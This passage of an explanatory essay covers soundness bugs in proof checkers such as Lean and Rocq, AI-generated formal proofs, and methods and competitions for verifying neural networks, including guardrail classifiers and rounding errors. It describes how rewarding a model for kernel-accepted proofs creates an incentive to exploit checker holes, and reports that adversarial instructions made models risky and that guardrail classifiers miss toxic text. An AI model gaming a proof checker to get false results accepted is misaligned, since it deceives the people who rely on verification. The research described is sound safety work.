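Typing an ordinary proof would not trigger this bug, because the part of Lean that reads what users type checks these parameters. An attacker has to run a program inside Lean that passes the definition directly to the kernel. Lean's developers called it an implementation bug, not a flaw in the underlying theory. That seems right, but the kernel's users depend on the implementation.

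nanoda did check the place that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that picks a field out of a structure also names the type of that structure, and nanoda didn't verify the name. Kumar's proof put an expression with a wrong name exactly where the official kernel wasn't looking, so it passed both checkers for different reasons. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix was out a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar had used an older copy. He thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

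The fix for Lean took an hour, and Lean (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day as Gopinathan's report. The implications for independent checkers are less clear. Brossard concluded that rechecking a proof with a second program had not been enough to guard against this flaw. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as replying that independent checking still works, because the trick needed a different bug in each of two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

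The developers have the stronger argument, with a reservation. Two separately written checkers are a strong defence against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to get past both. Someone deliberately looking for bugs has to find one in each checker, which is harder but, as Kumar showed, possible. The checkers also have to be really independent. A third one, lean4lean, copied its treatment of these definitions from the official kernel and had the same bug. Lean (2026) now hosts an "arena" to which anyone can submit a kernel, on the grounds that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would catch.

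Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) had repaired another bug that allowed proofs of False, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list three further soundness bugs and one possible one, as well as several changes that only make the kernel stricter. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening." Other proof assistants have the same problem. People using Claude found seven kernel bugs in Rocq, which was already averaging about one critical bug a year when it was called Coq. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that users have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems.

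Holes in a proof checker matter more when language models write the proofs. For decades, the people writing proofs wanted to know whether their theorems were true, so holes that only a deliberate trick could exploit did little harm. Rewarding a language model whenever the kernel accepts its proof creates an incentive to find such holes, and the proofs can be too long for anyone to read.

A kernel bug is a fairly mild failure for someone with an honest proof, because they can run the proof file through the repaired kernel and see whether it still passes. Brossard, who worries about the use of Lean to certify security products and aircraft software, recommends doing this. Nobody should rely on the old result until the proof has been rechecked, but most honest proofs will probably pass unchanged.

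Users can also enlarge the trusted base themselves. Lean has a command that lets a proof settle a question by running compiled code, which is faster than working through the definitions but means trusting the compiler. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used this command in a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers whose real proof is extremely long. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the compiled version of one function, which extracts part of a text, didn't match its definition. Given an absurdly high position, the function should return an empty text according to its definition, but the compiled version returned the entire text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.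 The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of axioms for the theorem included the extra one about compiled code. Reading that list would have warned a user about this proof, but not about the Collatz proof.

### The cost of proof

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs was probably a bigger obstacle to verified software than anything in the trusted base. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked mainly on formal verification for twelve years, then moved to fuzzing because it finds real bugs in programs of millions of lines, whereas proofs didn't scale. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to a proof kernel). It has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, a ratio of about 19 to one. In CompCert the ratio is a little over five to one. A study of seL4 and other large developments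 suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement, so doubling the statement would make the proof about four times as long.

A proof also has to be updated when the program changes. After seL4's developers added one feature to the kernel, verifying it again took about a person-year. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who were critics of formal verification, had warned in 1979 that there was no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original.

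Some verifiers search for proofs automatically, which saves labour but creates another leak. Renaming a variable or reordering two assertions doesn't affect whether a program is correct, but either can make a proof that used to succeed fail or run out of time. Amazon's engineers have reported verified code that stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. To fix this, users have to know something about how the hidden search works. This is a little like a language model changing its answer when someone rewords the question, except that the verifier gives an error message instead of a wrong answer.

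AI has made proofs like these much less work in the past year. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so a model can make many attempts and a checker can reject the wrong ones. Donaldson, who dates the change to the models of late 2025, proved a sizeable theorem in Lean without having used Lean before. He also thinks the 1979 argument is much weaker if models can repair a proof whenever the program changes. In pure mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. A community of mathematicians had been working towards one since 2024.

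In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem did something similar for existing software. They started with tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source code. A fuzz test contains a rough specification, because its writer has decided which function to call and what must not happen. The fuzzer then tries as many inputs as it can. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they turned these tests into statements about all inputs and asked Claude to prove them. Claude succeeded for tests from 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

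EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to the compiled programs, so they don't have to assume that the compiler is correct. They cover single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They also depend on the correctness of Rocq's kernel, which checked them.

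OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the typical proof length as about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction, for a much weaker property than the one seL4's developers proved. The length seems to matter little when no person has to write the proof. While trying to prove that the programs could not fail, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, and wrote fixes for them. Failed proof attempts help find bugs because the step that can't be proved often points to an input that breaks the program.

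A proof that a program doesn't crash is a weak guarantee, because it could also hold for an image decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square. Claude proved a stronger result about the version of zlib in the Linux kernel, that it conforms to the published standard for the format, but most libraries don't have a standard precise enough for this. Donaldson points out that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification itself, and recommends that people review specifications carefully and test them, including by fuzzing.

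A proof about the RISC-V version of a library also doesn't automatically carry over to the x86 version, because a compiler produces different instructions for each. Most servers and a large share of personal computers have x86 chips. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof about a Linux program for x86, covering its execution from start to finish. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. The x86 instruction set is considerably harder to model than RISC-V, which is presumably why Anthropic and Theorem began with RISC-V.

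Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, approves of proofs about compiled programs but thinks they solve only a small part of the problem. The trusted base still includes models of the processor and of Linux, which are large and which someone has to check by other means. Keles contrasts this with a bug report, which anyone can confirm by running one input. An error in any model or definition that a proof relies on could invalidate the proof. Keles therefore wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to say which properties of which program they have proved, and what they trusted.

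Readers had less need to check the theorem statements behind verified software ten years ago. When researchers called seL4 or CompCert verified, other experts had examined the theorems and built on them, and a trivial theorem would have damaged the reputation of whoever proved it. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, and reviewers can't have kept up. Barring bugs in the proof checker's kernel, the proofs don't need human review, but the statements do, and reading one properly takes about as long as it ever did.

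Donaldson's next project applies these methods to the software that runs language models. He is attracted to it because the specification is unusually clean for such a large system. A definite formula determines how the network computes the next word from its weights and the text so far. The task is to prove that a fast, heavily optimised program gives the same results as that formula. If the project succeeds, users could trust the program much as they trust exact multiplication. The proof would not show that the network's answers are right, though, because the formula comes from training and can itself give wrong answers.

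## How properties of a neural network are proved

Nearly all proofs about a trained network's outputs show that, for every input in some region, the output satisfies some condition. For a network that labels photographs, the region might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel, and the condition might be that the label stays the same. This property is called local robustness. For a network that advises pilots, the region might be a range of speeds and distances, and the condition might be that the network never advises certain turns.

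A verifier usually turns the condition into an upper limit on a number. For example, an image classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. The label stays "cat" if the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat" is below zero everywhere in the region, and likewise for every other label. So the verifier has to show that the largest value of each difference is below zero.

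Nobody can prove such a property by trying every input. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each may stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures to check, a number with 1,466 digits. An "attack", software that searches for an input that breaks the property, can sometimes find one quickly. But *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often conclude from a failed attack that a network is robust, which is a mistake because the search may have missed a bad input.

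### Bounding the output of a small network

Verifiers avoid trying inputs by calculating with whole ranges at once. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

One of the two terms is always zero and the other is the absolute value of x, so the largest possible y is 1. A verifier has to derive this bound without using that pattern.

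The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each value in the network, layer by layer. Suppose y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU then outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that y is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because x and −x can't both be positive, but the method treats the two ReLUs as independent. It therefore can't prove that y never exceeds 1.5, even though this is true.

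Splitting the problem at zero fixes this. If x is zero or more, then y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. The bound is now exact, but it takes two calculations instead of one.

A third method gets the exact bound without splitting. If the input s to a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

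$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) \le \frac{u\,(s - l)}{u - l}.$$

With l = −1 and u = 1, this is (s + 1)/2. Using it for both terms gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

The verifier keeps x in the formula until the end, so the two x's cancel.

Straight lines aren't always enough. Consider y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) over the same range. For positive x this is x − 2x = −x, and otherwise it is 0, so y is never above 0. Because of the minus sign, the verifier now needs a lower bound on the second ReLU. Any line αs, with a slope α between 0 and 1, lies on or below ReLU(s). If α is 0, the bound on y comes out as 1, and if α is 1, it comes out as 2. The best choice is α = ¼, which gives

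$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

No other slope does better, so this method can't prove that y stays at or below 0. Splitting at zero can.

A verifier that uses only straight lines is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true, because its upper bounds are never too low. But it isn't complete, since it fails to prove some true properties however long it runs. Most of the best verifiers therefore combine lines with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound:

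1. Bound the output over the whole region. If the bound is low enough, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, pick an undecided ReLU (one whose input could be positive or negative somewhere in the region) and split the problem into a case for each sign. Some verifiers cut up the input region instead.
3. Bound each case separately, drop the cases where the bound is now low enough, and go back to step 2 for the rest.
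4. If an input turns up that breaks the condition, stop, because the property is false.

Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, each remaining case is a linear problem that it can solve exactly. The procedure is therefore complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

### Why a proof can take exponentially long

Each split turns one case into two, so n undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. There are usually far fewer, because the inputs to many ReLUs keep the same sign throughout a small region, and a single good bound can settle a huge number of cases at once.

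There is probably no way to avoid the worst case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a property of this kind is NP-complete. This puts it among the hardest of all the problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. The standard way to show this is to disguise another NP-complete problem as a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of clauses true by setting each variable to true (1) or false (0). A clause might be "a or b or not c". One ReLU can compute whether that clause holds:

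$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

This is 0 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only setting that makes the clause false, and 1 for every other setting. The first output adds up the results for all the clauses and subtracts one less than the number of clauses, so it is 1 when every clause holds and lower otherwise. A second output can rule out fractions, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between. The first output can then reach 1 while the second stays at 0 exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

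Most computer scientists believe that no fast solver exists, but nobody has proved it. Gokavarapu and colleagues state as a proposition that any complete verifier must take exponential time on some networks. This is reasonable to expect, but known results don't establish it without the assumption that no fast solver exists.

Encoding a logical formula as a network also shows that other computations with networks are hard. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) applies this method to three tasks: integrating a ReLU network, solving the Poisson equation (a standard equation in physics) when a network supplies the data, and multiplying by a matrix whose entries a network encodes. For integration, suppose a network's output is positive near each solution of a formula and zero everywhere else. Its integral is then positive exactly when the formula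 has a solution. But if the formula has n variables and one solution, the output may be positive in only about one part in 2ⁿ of the space, and only an extremely precise integral would reveal that the solution exists.

Their result depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which roughly means that no algorithm for such formulas is much faster in general than trying every setting of the variables. If the hypothesis is true, then for networks with three hidden layers, no method of integration, even one that uses all the weights, can do substantially better in the worst case than Monte Carlo, which averages the network's output at random points. Monte Carlo typically needs about 100 times as many points for each extra correct digit. Networks with one hidden layer are easier, and Feischl and colleagues give fast methods for them.

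George3d6 treated the integral as the leaky tool and the network as the clean one, but here the difficulty comes from the network. Anyone who knows the simple rule for integrating a polynomial can apply it in seconds. A ReLU network is also an explicit formula, but that hardly helps in integrating it.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Useful proofs are still possible despite the worst cases. Katz and colleagues first tried their verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and scores five possible instructions. The system then issues the instruction with the lowest score. One property to prove might be that the network never advises a pilot to carry on when another aircraft is close and straight ahead.

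Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. By 2025, three tools could settle all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 tasks and found a counterexample in the other 47.

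Verifying a neural network is in one respect easier than verifying ordinary software. People wrote the proof for seL4 by hand, but nobody has to do that for ACAS Xu. If the developers retrain a network, they can run the verifier again, although it may not succeed with the new weights.

### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition since 2020, is the best public record of what verifiers can do. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025 a tool got 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong one. All the tools ran on rented machines of equal cost. The organisers don't know the right answer to most tasks. If two tools disagree, the one that reported the property false has to supply an input that violates it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check.

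Eight teams entered in 2025, one withdrew, and the organisers ranked the other seven. The networks in the 25 benchmarks (sets of related tasks) had between about a hundred and 138 million adjustable constants. α,β-CROWN won, using the straight-line bounds and branch and bound described above. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts by gradient steps much like those that train a network. In the main track, which had 16 of the benchmarks, it solved 2,575 of 2,699 tasks, or about 95%. The table gives its results on some benchmarks from both tracks.

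| Benchmark | Adjustable constants per network | Proved | Found false | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
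| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| ViT (small photographs, using transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because 1,080 of the tasks came from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. It's also not an estimate for networks in general, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its difficulty. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, they removed tasks that a simple verifier could solve.

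A larger network is not always harder to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every task for VGGNet16, by far the largest network in the table, though some of those tasks allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. The ViT networks are nearly two thousand times smaller, but more than a third of their tasks remained unsolved by every tool. They are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. These tasks remained unsolved even though the networks' makers had already cut them down to two or three layers to make them easier to verify, and the tasks allowed each brightness value to change by only one step out of 255.

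#### Wrong answers

Some of the tools gave wrong answers. Kaulen and colleagues scored the main track in two ways, which differ only in how much rounding error they allow when checking a counterexample. They counted 62 answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample under the strict version, and 495 under the more lenient one, which accepts more counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either version.

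Most of the errors came from SobolBox, which samples inputs, refines the most promising ones and, if it finds no violation, can report that the property is true. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of disguised 3-SAT problems, whose answers the organisers knew, 33 of its 43 answers were wrong because it treated a failed search as a proof. Three other tools solved all 100 of these problems, so not every instance of an NP-complete problem is hard.

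The other tools' errors are more worrying because they are harder to foresee. On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties were true. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. The lenient scoring penalised 19 answers, while the strict scoring penalised none and put NNV first on this benchmark. The wrong answers presumably came from NNV's mode for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, but a user who saw only the word "verified" could not tell such a guarantee from a proof.

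Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, consists of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as true, and CORA reported 18. Both tools use methods that should be sound, so the errors probably came from a bug or a rounding problem in the software. Anyone relying on a verifier's results therefore has to trust the verifier, just as they would trust a proof kernel, and a verifier is usually a much bigger program. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to output a proof of every property they report as true, so that a separate program could check the proof.

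#### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 ranked tools and 3,618 tasks in 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN won again, and vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. AI has evidently made good verification tools much easier to write, as it has in other areas, but code that a model wrote quickly needs careful checks for soundness.

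A deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, came ninth. It runs an attack, then tries straight-line bounds, and stops if neither works. It finished ahead of four other tools, partly because it attempted every benchmark and most of those four did not. Its author wanted to see how much a person without special expertise or hardware could verify, and whether some benchmarks had become too easy.

Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem "despite significant efforts over the last years".

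### What the proved properties leave out

Local robustness, the most common property in this field, doesn't guarantee that the label is right. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. If a network labels a photograph of a dog "cat", a proof of robustness guarantees that it will give every slightly altered version of that photograph the same wrong label. The two ViT networks in the competition label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

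Each proof also covers only a very small region of possible inputs. A second photograph of the same cat, taken a moment later, will differ from the first by more than one brightness step at many pixels, so it lies outside that region. A proof for one photograph therefore gives hardly any assurance about the next. By comparison, the proof of binary search covers every sorted list.

Users most want a proof that the network outputs "cat" for every picture of a cat and for no other picture. Even a perfect verifier would have no such statement to prove, because stating it requires a precise definition of a cat picture, and people trained a network because they lacked one.

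Researchers sometimes use a second network to specify the property they want to prove. One VNN-COMP benchmark has a network that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula can determine whether a picture shows a vehicle 20 metres away, so the benchmark adds a second network that estimates the distance. A verifier can then prove that the estimate stays close to the request for every request in a range. This property would still hold if both networks were wrong in the same way, for example if the first drew a smudge and the second gave the requested distance for it.

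Until 2026, the format in which people write properties also had no direct way to compare two runs of a network. Such a comparison is needed to state, for example, that a larger input never leads to a smaller output. Some benchmark makers therefore had to build part of the property into the network itself. The new version of the format allows these comparisons, and tools have begun to support it, but people still need to know which property they want to state.

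#### Tasks with a definite right answer

Verification works much better on tasks that people can define exactly. Part of the NN4Sys benchmark covers learned indexes, which are networks that help find an item in a database, as binary search does, by predicting its position. The correct position is known, so the benchmark can specify how far off the prediction may be for each range of inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark. A program can then search only the positions within the allowed error of the prediction, and it will find the item if it is there. This is the kind of guarantee that classical tools offer, though the benchmark uses simplified versions of the networks.

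Other benchmarks take their specifications from engineering. One checks whether a network's plan for running a power grid stays within the physical limits of the lines and generators, allowing for a tolerance. Another, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six inputs. Its properties apply to every state of the system within fixed limits, not just to a small region around one example. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 cersyve tasks, proving six properties and refuting six.

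The lack of guarantees therefore has at least as much to do with the task as with the network. When a network does a well-defined task with a few inputs, a proof can cover every possible input. But people mostly use networks for other tasks, because classical methods already exist for many of the well-defined ones.

Even a good specification of a network may not cover the system around it. If an ACAS Xu network never advises a certain turn in a certain situation, the aircraft could still collide, because each turn changes the network's next input. Most VNN-COMP properties concern the network alone. Sasaki et al. report on a 2026 competition in verifying a network together with the vehicle or machine it controls, which is a harder problem.

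### Proofs about language models

Language models are harder to verify because they are far larger than the networks in VNN-COMP and their inputs are text. One can define the pictures close to a given one by changing each pixel slightly, but there is no equally simple way to define the sentences that mean nearly the same as a given one. To work around this, the safeNLP benchmark uses software to reword a sentence in several ways, converts each version into a list of 30 numbers, and takes the smallest box that contains them all. The property to be proved is that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. More than half of these properties turned out to be false, but a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence, so it's unclear how many of the counterexamples could arise from real text.

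One could instead try to prove a property for all texts up to a certain length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may need about as many runs as there are texts. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. The paper proposes translating the model into a simpler kind of machine that existing methods can analyse, but the translation is partly approximate and handles only one-layer transformers.

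#### BEAVER: one prompt, many responses

A more practical approach is to fix the prompt and analyze the responses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a response has a given property. The user supplies an "oracle", a program that checks whether a finished response has the property.

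BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses by repeatedly taking the most probable branch it has not yet processed. If the response on that branch is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and each token becomes a new branch. If the response is finished, the oracle checks whether it passes or fails. Suppose the responses that passed have a total probability of 0.55, those that failed have 0.25, and the unprocessed branches have the remaining 0.20. Then the true probability of passing is between 0.55 and 0.75. These limits are valid whenever the user stops, and they can only get closer together as the search continues.

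The user also chooses a tolerance, and BEAVER keeps going until no remaining branch has a probability above it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model, and that a tolerance of zero would give the exact answer. The margin of error can be much larger than the tolerance, because the probabilities of the leftover branches add up. With a tolerance of one in a million, half a million leftover branches could together hold up to half of the total probability. Long responses make this likely. Even if a model gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000.

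For this reason, it is much easier to prove that a prompt is risky than that it is safe. Suppose a prompt counts as safe if harmless responses have a total probability of at least 99%. BEAVER can prove the prompt risky by finding harmful responses with a total probability of more than 1%, but to prove it safe, BEAVER has to find harmless responses that total at least 99%.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, looking for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as did a sampling method that also gives valid bounds. They also wrapped requests in adversarial instructions drawn at random from a large set. For every task and model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such instructions made the model risky.

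These are proofs about full-sized language models, which most researchers had thought infeasible. Each proof applies to a single prompt, so a reworded prompt needs a new one. The statement about adversarial instructions covers more prompts, but it is a statistical estimate. All the results depend on the oracle, which can be anything from a search for certain words to another trained classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so a proof can show only how often responses satisfy whatever the oracle checks.

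#### Guardrail classifiers

Companies often put a guardrail classifier in front of a language model to block harmful requests. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that such classifiers catch everything in a given category. They chose toxic text as the category and trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

They didn't attempt to verify the whole network. By the last layer, a classifier has turned the text into a long list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. The last layer multiplies these by its weights, adds the products and a constant b, and puts the total through a sigmoid to get a score between 0 and 1. The classifier blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew boxes around the resulting lists of numbers. In a box where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and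 uᵢ, the lowest total is

$$\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b.$$

The sigmoid always rises with its input, so if this total gives a score above the threshold, every other point in the box does too. There are no ReLUs to split at this stage, and the calculation is exact and almost instant.

For all three classifiers, every box failed because some point inside it scored too low, whether there was one large box or several small ones. As with safeNLP, such a point might not correspond to any text, and there is no way to turn it back into a prompt. Kezins and colleagues reply that some of the toxic texts they started from already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so the classifiers do miss real toxic texts. This is a good answer, but it also means that running the classifiers on those texts would have exposed the failures, since any box drawn around a text that gets through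 must fail.

They then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same data and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would block. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the results were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's result to 100%, but in a test on 200 texts, more than a third of those it then flagged were harmless. The accuracy of these percentages depends on how well the distributions match real toxic text. Llama was the best classifier on ordinary tests but the hardest to describe this way. A single box around its known toxic examples captured only 23% of new ones.

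The regions come entirely from the examples, so the proofs guarantee nothing about kinds of harm that the examples leave out. The proofs also don't cover the earlier layers, which make up nearly all of the network and turn a prompt into the numbers that the last layer receives.

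## Rounding errors and the gap between a verified model and a running one

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network as a formula over the real numbers, in which every sum is exact. A running network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. A lot of classical software uses the same arithmetic, so rounding is a leak in both kinds of tool. They differ in how far the rounding errors spread and in what people can prove about those errors.

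### Why the order of a sum matters

Double precision, the usual format for scientific work, keeps 53 binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, but just above that it can hold only the even ones. The number 2⁵³ + 1 therefore has to become one of its neighbours. If the computer rounds down,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

On paper, both expressions equal 1.

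Formats with fewer digits have the same problem with everyday numbers. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight binary digits of precision. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If we start from 1 and add them one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1.

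Graphics chips (GPUs), which run most large networks, split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. The last digits of the total can depend on how the software splits the sum.

Each step is predictable because the IEEE 754 standard specifies the result of every addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root down to the last digit. As with the signed byte, problems arise when a programmer thinks in ordinary numbers and the machine uses something slightly different.

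### A quadratic equation that goes wrong

School mathematics leaks in this way too. The equation x² − 10⁸x + 1 = 0 has one root near 10⁸ and one near 10⁻⁸. The textbook formula for the small root is

$$x = \frac{10^8 - \sqrt{10^{16} - 4}}{2}.$$

In double precision this comes to about 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, which is a quarter too small.

The square root is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ less than 10⁸. Near 10⁸, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer stores the closest one, 10⁸ − 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. The error is only about 5 parts in 10¹⁷. But the formula then subtracts this number from 10⁸, giving 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The subtraction itself is exact, but it cancels the correct leading digits, so the earlier rounding error becomes large relative to the result.

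Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by 10⁸ + √(10¹⁶ − 4) gives

$$x = \frac{2}{10^8 + \sqrt{10^{16} - 4}}.$$

This version doesn't subtract two nearly equal numbers, so the computer gets 10⁻⁸, correct to about 16 digits. The two formulas are algebraically equivalent, so the user has to know how the computer rounds to choose between them. The error is easy to catch, though, because putting 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ back into the equation gives about 0.25 instead of 0.

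Numerical analysts also have theorems about how large such errors can get. Barring overflow and extremely small numbers, a basic operation returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is at most some constant u in size. In double precision u is 2⁻⁵³, and in 32-bit arithmetic it is 2⁻²⁴. For a sum of n products, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and so on, the total error is at most

$$\left((1+u)^n - 1\right)\,\sum_i |a_i b_i|.$$

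Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this bound holds whatever order the computer adds the products in. For 3,072 products in double precision, the factor in front is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹³. But the bound is relative to the size of the terms, and if they nearly cancel, as they did in the quadratic, the answer can be much smaller than the terms.

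Functions such as sine and the exponential are less predictable than the basic operations, because the C language leaves their exact results to each implementation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy called CORE-MATH, a library of correctly rounded functions with formally verified algorithms. A correctly rounded function returns the true value rounded to a representable number under the format's rounding rule. Each input therefore has only one acceptable result, which every machine using the library should return.

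A program can round correctly at every step and still be inaccurate, as the quadratic shows. Manino and colleagues give another example, the function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use as an activation function. Mathematically, it never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. They also mention that errors in converting between number formats have destroyed a $370 million rocket and, in an air-defence missile, led to soldiers' deaths. Classical tools have better theorems about rounding than networks do, but those theorems help only if programmers use them.

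### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues argued at ICML 2025 that calling a verifier sound can mean two things. A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if its bounds always contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic. It has *practical soundness* if its bounds contain every output that the running network can produce with rounding. Theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness, as a simple sum shows. The example in this table comes from slides about the group's work by the car-parts company Continental (2026).

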